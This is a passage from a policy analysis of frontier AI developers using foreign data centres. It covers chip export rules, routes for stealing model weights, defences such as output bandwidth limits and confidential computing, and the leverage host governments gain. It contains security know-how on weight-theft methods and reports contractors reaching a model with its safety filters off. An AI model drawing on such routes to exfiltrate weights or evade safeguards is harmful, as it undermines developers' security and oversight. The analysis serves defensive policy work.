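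Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every few years. Some recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final user has a US headquarters or parent company. It does not regulate model weights, and it formally removes the diffusion rule's export category for them.

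Companies reacted quickly. Jeong reports that Damac, a UAE company known to have supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The rule covers Europe too. Moonshot had also asked about capacity there, mostly for inference but partly for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

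Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the matter. It also reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is late with a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. Part of the delay predates the rule and arose because OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to train models on their models' answers. The new limits on computing could push the release into 2027. Both developers have an interest in describing the restrictions as harmful, but Moonshot's estimate is plausible for a company that cannot replace the chips at home.

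It is not yet clear how strictly the US government will enforce the rule. It could grant licences freely. A seller also needs a licence only if it knows who the customer is, and a local shell company like the one in Kuala Lumpur can hide that. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers an outcome between robust enforcement and a deal with China more likely than either.

### What carries over to US developers

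The Chinese case shows that training can move within months when a developer has enough to gain and the servers are already in place. One Beijing company took over a lease for 200 servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. A US developer could rent spare capacity just as quickly, but if it needed a gigawatt in one place, someone would first have to build the site.

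The gain is also much smaller for a US developer. Moving abroad let Chinese developers use chips that they could not legally buy at home. US developers can buy those chips at home, so they would gain only earlier or cheaper power, which is worth little unless a US project is badly delayed.

Chinese developers may also have less to lose from theft. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3, so a thief who took them before release would gain at most a head start. The leading US developers keep the weights of their best models secret. None of the reports on Chinese training abroad mentions stolen weights, but this is poor evidence that a closed model would be safe in the same data centres.

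The United States could restrict these arrangements even though it was neither the home state nor the host state, because its export law covers Nvidia's chips wherever they are. A US developer's home state also controls the chips, so Washington could stop a US developer's move abroad more easily than Beijing could stop a Chinese developer's.

For now, the rule may make moving abroad easier for US developers. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching US customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. A US developer short of power at home could therefore find chips in Southeast Asia that are already installed and connected to the grid.

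## How model weights could be stolen from a foreign site

A US developer that rented spare capacity in Southeast Asia would be keeping its weights in a building designed and maintained by others. More strangers could get near the weights than at the developer's own site in Texas. Whether the weights would be much less safe depends on how thieves could take them and how well developers protect them at home.

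### RAND's routes and security levels

Later assessments mostly use the framework from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). After interviewing more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and similar access to closed networks, physical entry, supply chain attacks, and recruiting or coercing people. Attackers have used the great majority of the 38 against real computer systems.

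RAND also defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year |
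| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

Developers publish little about their security, so outsiders can only estimate how strong it is. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use internally, put the leading developers at roughly SL3. Anthropic's description of its own defences is consistent with this. According to *Anthropic's August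 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document, Anthropic designs its defences to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks, which Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements for the top security level, SL5. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and think some of it may need government help. The Institute for Progress's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme for the same purpose.

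### Hacking from a distance

Hacking over the internet is probably the threat that moving abroad changes least. A hacker in a third country can attack a server in Malaysia in much the same way as one in Virginia, and the two servers run similar software with similar flaws. Defenders everywhere also have less time than they used to to fix those flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

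Every new site gives hackers another copy of the weights to attack, and they only need to breach the least secure one. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. A new site in Ohio would add to the risk too, but a developer rushing to get power abroad may have fewer providers to choose from.

An operator can also weaken security through the equipment it uses to manage its servers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a small processor on each server that lets administrators restart the server, change its basic settings and update its firmware remotely. This processor works independently of the server's operating system, and researchers have found flaws in such processors that allow a full remote takeover. A developer that rents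 servers therefore depends on the operator to protect its management network.

Foreign networks matter more when a developer splits training between countries, because the sites must exchange updates throughout the run. Local telephone and cable companies may carry this traffic, and the host state's intelligence service may be able to tap it. Encryption makes a tapped copy useless without the key. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. They leave open whether anyone, even with this protection, can secure a long-distance link against a capable state.

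### People who can enter the building

Technicians need regular access to an AI data centre because hardware often fails. Guo and Tomlinson write that at the largest sites this happens daily and sometimes hourly. A developer can limit who touches the machines that hold its weights, but it can't keep everyone out.

A foreign operator will probably hire most of its technicians and guards locally, and the developer may know little about them. RAND lists bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired among the ways to steal weights through people. To guard against these, Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting. Only people vetted at the highest level, which involves interviews with the candidate and with references, could enter the protected area without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough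 for SL5 without government help.

Government help with vetting staff is harder to get abroad. US agencies hold fewer records on a technician who has always lived in Malaysia or the UAE, and the host state's police hold most of the useful ones. If the developer is worried about the host state itself, a clean report from those police gives little assurance. The developer could send its own vetted staff, but a large site needs many people, and few engineers may want to move.

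Vetting is also imperfect at home. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, and that many of their technical staff are foreign citizens whom the companies could not replace. Thiergart's example of an insider was an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip designs. Wherever the servers were, most of a developer's researchers would keep working from its offices at home, so the risk that one of them steals the weights would hardly change.

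Of the ways to steal weights, physical entry changes the most when a site is abroad. RAND's examples range from planting a small device to an armed break-in and a military takeover. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer, so even a short visit may be enough. A foreign intelligence service has to get its people past American police and guards who work for American companies to enter a US site, but in its own country it can approach the guards directly or watch the building for as long as it likes.

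RAND did not include this advantage in its main assessment, where it assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil, whether hacking or physical.

The host state could also try to pick up the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off, which can reveal what they are processing. The equipment to do this usually has to be near the building. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that current data centre standards rarely require enough protection against this, except at classified sites.

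### Tampered equipment and neighbours

Data centres in Texas and Abu Dhabi use chips and servers from much the same factories, so a developer can't avoid tampered equipment by building at home. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the rush for AI hardware has left its supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. Malicious firmware is especially hard to remove because it runs beneath the operating system and can survive replacing the disk or reinstalling the system.

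A foreign site adds opportunities for tampering after the equipment leaves the factory. Parts pass through local customs and warehouses, and a spy could swap one during a repair. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers examine critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Someone the developer trusts would have to do this on site, so the developer would still need to vet that person.

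Other tenants are a further risk in shared data centres. Shah and Feldman's Lawfare article *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) describes colocation, in which several companies rent racks of servers in one data centre and share its power, cooling and network connections. An American developer's rack could stand inches from a Chinese company's, and landlords rarely disclose who their other tenants are. A tenant or contractor could plant a listening device or replace a part with an altered one. Flaws in shared software have also let one tenant see into another's systems. Guo and Tomlinson add that a chip may still hold one customer's data when the next customer starts using it if the operator has not properly cleared its memory.

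Shah and Feldman write that more than 90 per cent of public data centres use colocation but hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. This suggests that other tenants pose less of a risk to a giant training campus, which is likely to have a single main customer, than to a small site that serves local users. But the small site also holds a complete copy of the weights.

American and Chinese companies compete for the same space abroad, as the Beijing company's lease in Malaysia showed. Shah and Feldman think tampering is much easier overseas, where oversight is weaker, but they give no example of anyone stealing weights this way. A developer can largely avoid the risk by renting a whole building, though that may be difficult in Southeast Asia, where space is scarce.

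### What the home state can see

Two researchers gave Transformer their opinions on the risk of theft in 2024. Yusuf Mahmood expected it to be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights" abroad. Konstantin Pilz said that China would find it "a lot easier" to steal them, partly because US agencies have more limited reach abroad.

In the United States, the FBI can question staff, search premises with a warrant, follow a suspected spy and warn the company. Abroad, it usually needs the host state's permission. A host that took part in the theft would have good reason to refuse, and a friendly one might act too slowly. US intelligence agencies can still spy abroad and might learn of a plot by intercepting the planners' messages. Stopping it would be harder, because they could not simply arrest a technician at the foreign site.

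Which country hosts the site therefore matters as much as whether the site is abroad. Norway and Britain have capable counterintelligence services that work closely with American ones, and neither country has much reason to help China obtain the weights. A developer might reasonably consider a well-guarded site in Norway safer than a shared building in Virginia. Mahmood and Pilz were discussing the Gulf, and their concerns apply less to close allies.

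### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are large compared with most of what a data centre needs to send out, so developers can make theft harder by limiting outgoing data. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in

16 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

At 1 megabit per second, copying the weights would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, instead of a single night. The company would have many chances to notice the theft during that time, and the developer may have replaced the model by the end of it.

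Anthropic introduced an early version of these limits in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Its systems look for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it. Anthropic hopes to eventually set the limits so low that an intruder who controlled much of its network would still struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces its limits in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware. An intruder with enough control over the network might be able to raise limits enforced there. To raise a hardware limit, the intruder would need access to the device itself, which the operator's technicians may already have at a foreign site.

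A thief could also cut the copying time from 185 days to about 46 by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, which would make the model somewhat worse. The limit has to cover all of the site's connections together, or the thief could divide the copy between them.

How low a developer can set the limit depends on what the site does. If a model sends each user 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at about four bytes each, a limit of 1 megabit per second is enough for only about 600 users at a time. Serving 100,000 users at once would take 160 megabits per second, and at that rate a thief could send out two terabytes in about 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output the site needs to send. They suggest removing the model's written reasoning before sending its answers, or sending only summaries of research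 results. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

Training at a single site sends out little data until the run ends. The developer then usually wants the finished weights at home, but sending them over the network would exceed the limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry the weights on encrypted drives, much as the Beijing engineers carried theirs out of Malaysia. A site that only serves users doesn't need this exception because it has no reason to send the weights back.

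Training across several sites is much harder to reconcile with a low bandwidth limit. A two-terabyte update that took 185 days to arrive would be useless. Thiergart and colleagues mention sending updates on drives once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that their rules may make this kind of training impossible. Splitting a run between sites is also one way for US developers to get around a local power shortage without going abroad. Very strict security could therefore increase the need for a single enormous site, the hardest kind to supply with power.

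A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop a technician from leaving with a drive, or a thief from stealing a copy kept elsewhere. It also can't protect secrets that contain very little data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone could pass on some of the techniques behind a model in a brief conversation, or learn them by glancing at a screen.

### Protecting the weights themselves

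#### Encryption with keys held at home

If a developer encrypts its stored weights and keeps the keys at home, a thief who takes a drive gets nothing useful. The developer can also stop sending keys to a site it no longer trusts, so that machines there can't load the weights again after a restart. Encryption works for both training and inference, but it only protects the weights while they are stored or being transferred. Ordinary chips can only calculate with decrypted weights, so an attacker who controls a running machine may be able to copy them from its memory.

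#### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the hardware. The protection depends on remote attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. Before the developer sends any weights, a server at home requests a signed statement of the foreign machine's identity and software. If both are on the approved list, the home server sends the decryption key for the weights, encrypted so that only that machine's protected hardware can read it. The machine then decrypts the weights inside that hardware. Guo and Tomlinson write that this keeps the data from hackers, the operating system and the operator of the data centre. Confidential computing would therefore be especially useful in a foreign data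 centre run by another company.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some protection depends on the server's main processor, so a weakness there could expose the weights. Current systems also can't stop an attacker from combining approved operations in a way that leaks data. Attestation can show that a machine is running the approved software, but that software may still have flaws.

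Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. This gap is serious at a foreign site, because the host state's intelligence service may be able to get inside the building. For now, confidential computing protects weights better against a curious operator or a remote hacker than against an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory.

Confidential computing can in principle protect both training and inference. Inference is easier to protect because it needs far fewer chips. The many chips in a training run constantly exchange data, and all the connections between them also need encryption. Developers will therefore probably be able to rely on confidential computing for foreign inference before they can rely on it for frontier training.

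#### Tamper-evident hardware

Seals and sensors can show that someone has opened a machine, and some devices can erase their secrets when opened. Thiergart and colleagues want such protection around the processor cores and memory, where the weights are readable during a calculation. This would help with both training and inference.

The developer still needs to hear about the alarm and act on it. That is difficult at a site where technicians open machines every day for repairs, since most alarms would be false. A seal also can't reveal changes made to the chip before the factory sealed it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a back door built in during manufacturing could bypass every other protection.

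#### Keeping the newest weights at home

A developer could serve foreign users with an older model and keep its best one at home. If the older model were no better than those anyone can download, a thief would gain very little. Brookings similarly describes the policy choice as deciding which work and assets can go to which countries, and on what conditions.

This protects weights only when the foreign site runs inference for users. A developer that trains its next model abroad creates its newest weights there, and research inference often needs those weights too. Foreign customers would also get a worse product and might switch to a competitor.

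A developer may want extra protection even for the weights of a public model. According to the blogger's account of Anthropic's report, Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public, had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only by invitation. Fable 5 differed mainly in having extra filters to block dangerous requests. A foreign site that served only Fable 5 would therefore also have held the weights of Mythos 5, and a thief could have run them without the filters.

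#### Planning ahead

Many of the strongest protections must be built into a data centre from the start. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks, controlled entrances and buildings that meet the standards for handling US intelligence secrets. They warn that developers can't add such features at short notice, and that chip makers need years to build in new security features. A developer that goes abroad to save time would find these standards hardest to meet in existing data centres, which are the ones it could use soonest.

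### How much the location adds

A foreign copy usually adds to the risk of theft instead of replacing it, because the developer will probably keep another copy at home. Suppose that thieves have a 20 per cent chance of stealing the home copy and a separate 10 per cent chance of stealing the foreign one. The chance that they get at least one is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28,

so the foreign site adds 8 percentage points. If the home copy already had a 90 per cent chance of theft, the same foreign site would add only 1 point, since 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.91. The figures are illustrative, but they show that location matters less when security at home is poor. It would matter more if US sites approached SL5 and foreign ones did not.

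These differences could change a developer's decision. In the earlier example of a $5 billion theft, an added risk of 7 percentage points canceled the UAE's financial advantage, so moving there would be a bad choice if the risk rose by 8 points but not if it rose by 1.

How much a foreign site adds to the risk of theft also depends on the thief. If no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable states, a state like China may not need a foreign site to steal American weights. A foreign site matters more for attackers who would struggle to break into one in the United States, such as a less capable host state or a criminal group that has bribed a local technician. The claim that weights are less safe abroad is therefore most convincing for sites where the operator's security is poor or the host state might take part in the theft, and weaker for a dedicated building in an allied country.

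Some kinds of copying don't depend on where the model is hosted. In distillation, someone asks a model many questions and uses the answers to train another model to behave like it. Guo and Tomlinson describe how attackers automate this on a large scale. They need only an account, so they can distil a model in Virginia from anywhere in the world. This doesn't give them the original weights, but the imitation may be good enough for many purposes. Anthropic expects stronger defences against distillation to make stealing weights more attractive. If so, developers that make distillation harder will also need to protect their foreign sites better.

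People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at companies that label its data had obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models. They had had access for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took the weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

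The public record contains leaks of weights, but little about theft from data centres. In 2024 RAND counted one definite and one arguable leak of a leading model, neither of which could be undone. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which someone posted online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral, which an employee of one of its early customers leaked in January 2024. In both cases the weights came from people who had received them legitimately, so better data-centre security would not have prevented the leaks.

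*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists more recent lapses, including one in which Anthropic accidentally published the source code for Claude Code. It also mentions a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Neither this list nor Shah and Feldman's article includes a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights, at home or abroad.

This is only weak evidence that the weights have been safe. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. RAND writes that most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of the top state operations they know of.

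## What a host government could compel

A host government doesn't have to get past a site's guards as a thief does, because it controls the police, the courts and often the power company. It could order the operator to hand over data, cut off the electricity, use any shares it owns in the developer to put pressure on the company, or take over the building.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of data centres outside the United States, explains that international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over conduct in its territory. A state can also claim jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. An American company running servers in Abu Dhabi is therefore subject to two governments, whose orders may conflict. Neither government gains control of the machines just by claiming jurisdiction, because someone at the site still has to carry out its orders.

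### Four kinds of pressure

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Pressure | What the host gains | How quickly | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful orders | Users' data, changes to the service, possibly the weights | Days to months | Go to court, keep the keys at home, withdraw the service |
| Control over power and permits | Concessions from a developer that is losing money | Hours for power, months for permits | Move work to other sites, generate power on site |
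| Investment stakes | Information and some influence over strategy | Months to years | Limit investors' rights, raise money elsewhere |
| Seizure | Buildings, chips and any readable weights | Hours to occupy, longer to operate | Withhold keys, staff and updates, claim compensation |

Friendly governments also make heavy demands on technology companies. Britain and Sweden have asked companies to build ways around their own encryption (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, 2026). In February 2025, after reports of a secret British order, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. An AI developer could also respond to an order by withdrawing, but it would lose its local customers and perhaps the money it had spent on the site.

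A host government may want the questions users ask a model as much as the model's weights. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of Gulf AI strategies, notes that a ministry's questions can reveal which crises the ministry is preparing for, and that a national oil company's questions can reveal its production forecasts. Encrypting the stored weights does not protect records of these questions.

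A host government could cut the power, which is quicker and needs no access to the computers. A new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a week without power would cost about $46 million. A training run could resume from its last saved copy, so the developer would lose time but not the model. On-site generators help only while fuel keeps arriving, and the host may also control the fuel supply. Officials could also apply pressure less openly, by delaying engineers' visas or holding replacement parts at customs.

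Investment gives a host government influence over a developer without an open dispute. Sovereign investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. A minority shareholder usually can't order a company to hand over its weights, but a developer that expects to need more money has a reason to keep its investors happy. OpenAI was discussing a new financing round with funds in the region in November 2026.

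In the clearest example of such influence, an American company changed the conduct of a company in the host country, the United Arab Emirates. When Microsoft bought a minority stake and a board seat in G42 for $1.5 billion in 2024, one condition was that G42 end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology companies. Microsoft's money was probably not enough by itself, since G42 also wanted Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models.

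Seizure would give the host government the most, but the host could probably do it only once, because it would scare off other investors. Threatening seizure, which Aschenbrenner also warned of, could win concessions while the data centre kept running and generating tax revenue.

### The obsolescing bargain

A host government's power over a company grows after the company invests. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company invests, it can choose between countries, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine or a refinery, it can't move the facility, and the host can demand a larger share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues apply similar reasoning to data centres, writing that governments can more easily regulate and negotiate with a company that has "sunk capital" in their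 country.

Their financial model gives a rough idea of how much the balance could change. A 100 MW site in the UAE is worth about $350 million more than one in the United States, so a developer with both options would refuse to pay more than that in extra charges. Once the UAE site is open, leaving means waiting about two years for a new one at home. With a value of $10 billion and a discount rate of 6 per cent, the wait costs

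$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06<sup>2</sup>) = about $1.1 billion.

The host could therefore demand about three times as much as before, even without counting the abandoned building. It would have less power over a developer that could quickly rent chips elsewhere.

#### Iran's oil in 1951

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, had rights to produce oil in much of south-western Iran that were due to last until 1993. It had built the world's largest refinery at Abadan. Yew and colleagues describe how the company used complicated royalty formulas to contain disputes over profits. In December 1950 the American-owned company Aramco agreed to share its profits equally with Saudi Arabia, which made Iran's terms look poor. Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the industry in March 1951, and the last British staff left Abadan that October.

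Iran now had the oil and the refinery but could hardly sell any oil. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company threatened to sue buyers, the British government backed a boycott, and Western companies controlled most of the world's tankers. Iran's production fell from about 240 million barrels in 1950 to roughly 10 million in 1952, while neighbouring countries increased theirs. In August 1953 the United States and Britain supported a coup that removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. A group of foreign companies took over production the next year and gave Iran half the profits. Iran remained the formal owner, and Anglo-Iranian kept only a 40 per cent share of the group.

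Iran could take the refinery, but it depended on foreigners to make money from it. Yew and colleagues find a similar problem in the 1970s. New contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal control, but countries that couldn't examine what the oil companies were doing had little real authority over them.

#### How far AI resembles oil

AI chips age whether or not anyone uses them, unlike Iran's oil, which lost none of its usefulness in the ground. Chips also account for most of the cost of a data centre, so a host that seized one would need to spend most of the original investment again within a few years. It would probably also need US permission to buy the new chips. The developer's bargaining position therefore improves each time the chips need replacing, whereas the investor Vernon described steadily loses bargaining power.

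Oil companies went to Iran for its oil, whereas AI companies, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge, present themselves as bringing the valuable resource with them. The host provides land and electricity, which many other countries can also offer. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* adds that AI computing depends on several inputs, such as chips, software, energy and data centres, so no country can impose an oil-style embargo by controlling a single place. CSIS still expects some leverage, but a far more limited kind.

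The host may also have the most money tied up in the building. At Stargate UAE, for example, OpenAI can withdraw with little loss until it signs a lease, and if it did, the Emirati owner would have to find another tenant. Vernon's argument applies much better to a US company that owns its foreign data centre and the chips inside it.

Of all the parts of a data centre, model weights are the least like oil. Iran needed tankers and foreign buyers to profit from the oil assets it had seized, but a host government with a readable copy of a model could run it on tens of the chips it had seized.

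### Dependence on foreign capacity

The dependence Brookings warns of would be most serious for large training clusters. It could also lead the United States to promise to defend the countries that host them, so a host could benefit without threatening to switch anything off.

The history of oil partly supports the claim by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that a single-digit share of the world's AI capacity could be enough for leverage. In late 1973, Arab producers cut output by roughly 7 per cent of world supply, and the price of oil about quadrupled within months. A few countries could also come to hold a single-digit share of AI capacity. The Middle East Institute thinks the six Gulf states could together receive 5 to 10 per cent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade.

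But AI capacity grows much faster than oil production, so the world could replace a loss sooner. If capacity grows by 69 per cent a year, as in RAND's forecast, losing a share s puts it back by

ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(1.69) years.

Losing 5 per cent of world capacity would set global AI development back about five weeks. A developer that lost 20 per cent of its own capacity would fall back about five months and could lose its lead over a competitor. A host with a small share of world capacity could therefore seriously harm a company that had concentrated its work there, but would do much less harm to the whole industry.

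The host would also struggle to make its threat credible, because carrying it out would mean losing tax revenue and perhaps future chips, and a state-owned landlord would lose rent. Several hosts acting together would have more power, but *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building competing projects instead of coordinating as they do through OPEC. A developer can further reduce its risk by spreading its work among countries that are unlikely to act together.

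Brookings and Phillips-Robins et al. discuss this kind of leverage as a future possibility, and neither gives a case of a government threatening to withhold AI capacity that it hosts. An official could have made such a threat in private, and the developer might prefer to keep it quiet. Foreign governments have also had little to withhold so far, because most AI capacity is still in the United States.

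### After the weights have been copied

A developer and its home state have three main ways to discourage a host government from using its powers of compulsion. They can stop supplying chips, spare parts and software. They can refuse future deals. The developer can also delete the weights on site or, if it has encrypted them, withhold the keys.

Cutting off supplies works well against a host that wants to keep a data centre competitive, but much less well once the host has a readable copy of the weights, because the chips already on site can run the model for years. The host would struggle to train a successor, and its copy would fall behind newer models, but that might not matter if it wanted the model for cyberattacks or surveillance.

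The prospect of future deals restrains a host most before it obtains the weights. Afterwards, a host that hopes to buy more chips still has a reason not to use the stolen model openly or pass it to China. But if the host copied the weights secretly, it may expect to keep both the model and the deals. A lawful order is harder to hide, because the developer usually knows about it. The home state could then retaliate, although it still couldn't get the copy back.

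Deleting the weights or withholding the keys does not affect a readable copy that has already left the building, so the developer has to act before anyone copies the model. A developer that fears seizure should therefore decide in advance when it will stop sending keys, because waiting until soldiers arrive may be too late.

### Saudi Arabia's data embassies

A host can try to reassure developers by promising not to apply its own law to their data. On 14 April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). The draft would create "data embassies", data centres where a foreign country's law applies to the data and systems inside. In principle, a US developer could then keep its weights in Riyadh under US law.

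Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law provides for three types of hub. In a private hub, a foreign country alone would run the site, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). An extended hub would let a company operate the site under a foreign country's law. A virtual hub would let a service provider store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state. The last two seem more relevant to AI developers, which are private companies.

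The Saudi government had not enacted the draft by May 2026, more than a year after publishing it, so a developer can't yet rely on it for protection. The draft's main purpose is to decide whose law applies to the data. Despite its title, it does not regulate AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

Enforcement would remain difficult even if the law passed. If a US court ordered a Saudi operator not to release a developer's weights, US officials couldn't enter the building without Saudi permission, so they would need Saudi courts and police to cooperate in enforcing the order. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, a blog post by the company Introl, lists as an open question how Saudi courts would help with extended hubs.

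The arrangement is most reliable between countries that already trust each other. Estonia signed an agreement in 2017 to keep copies of important government data in Luxembourg, which has little reason to seize them. Even embassies can be seized when relations break down. In 1979, Iranian students occupied the US embassy in Tehran and took hostages, with their government's support. The International Court of Justice ruled against Iran in May 1980, but Iran didn't release the last hostages until January 1981.

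A data embassy would mainly give a developer grounds to refuse lawful orders. It wouldn't guarantee electricity or limit what a Saudi fund could ask for as a shareholder. It might discourage seizure by turning a dispute with a company into one with its government, but a host willing to break the agreement could still send in the police.

### Host states' fear of being cut off

Host governments also worry about what the United States could do to them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Customers in allied countries therefore lost access too.

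The US Commerce Department based its order partly on rules meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply these rules to every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

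Hosting the models would probably not have protected a country from this order. Mayer Brown reports that the order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. Even if a data centre in Abu Dhabi had the chips and electricity to run Fable 5 for local users, Anthropic would have had to switch the model off. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to frontier models is a privilege that the United States can withdraw within days, even from allies.

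Gulf governments had already learned that they had little control over some foreign-owned data centres. During the war with Iran, Amazon's facilities in the region both served local banks and processed targeting data for US military operations. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that nobody had meaningfully consulted the Gulf governments before the strikes began.

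To reduce their dependence, some hosts are using models they can keep. In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. The UAE has also invested in the French developer Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries combine such models with negotiated guarantees of access and local control over inference. A government with its own copy of an open model can keep using it even if the developer or Washington objects, though it may still need foreign chips.

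For a closed model, the host's best guarantee against a cutoff would be a local copy that works without the developer's permission. The developer would then have to give up the keys that let it disable the model if the host seized the site. As a compromise, the developer could let the host run an older model on its own and keep the keys to the newest one at home. The host could then keep essential services running after a cutoff, although it would still depend on the United States for the best models.

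## Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

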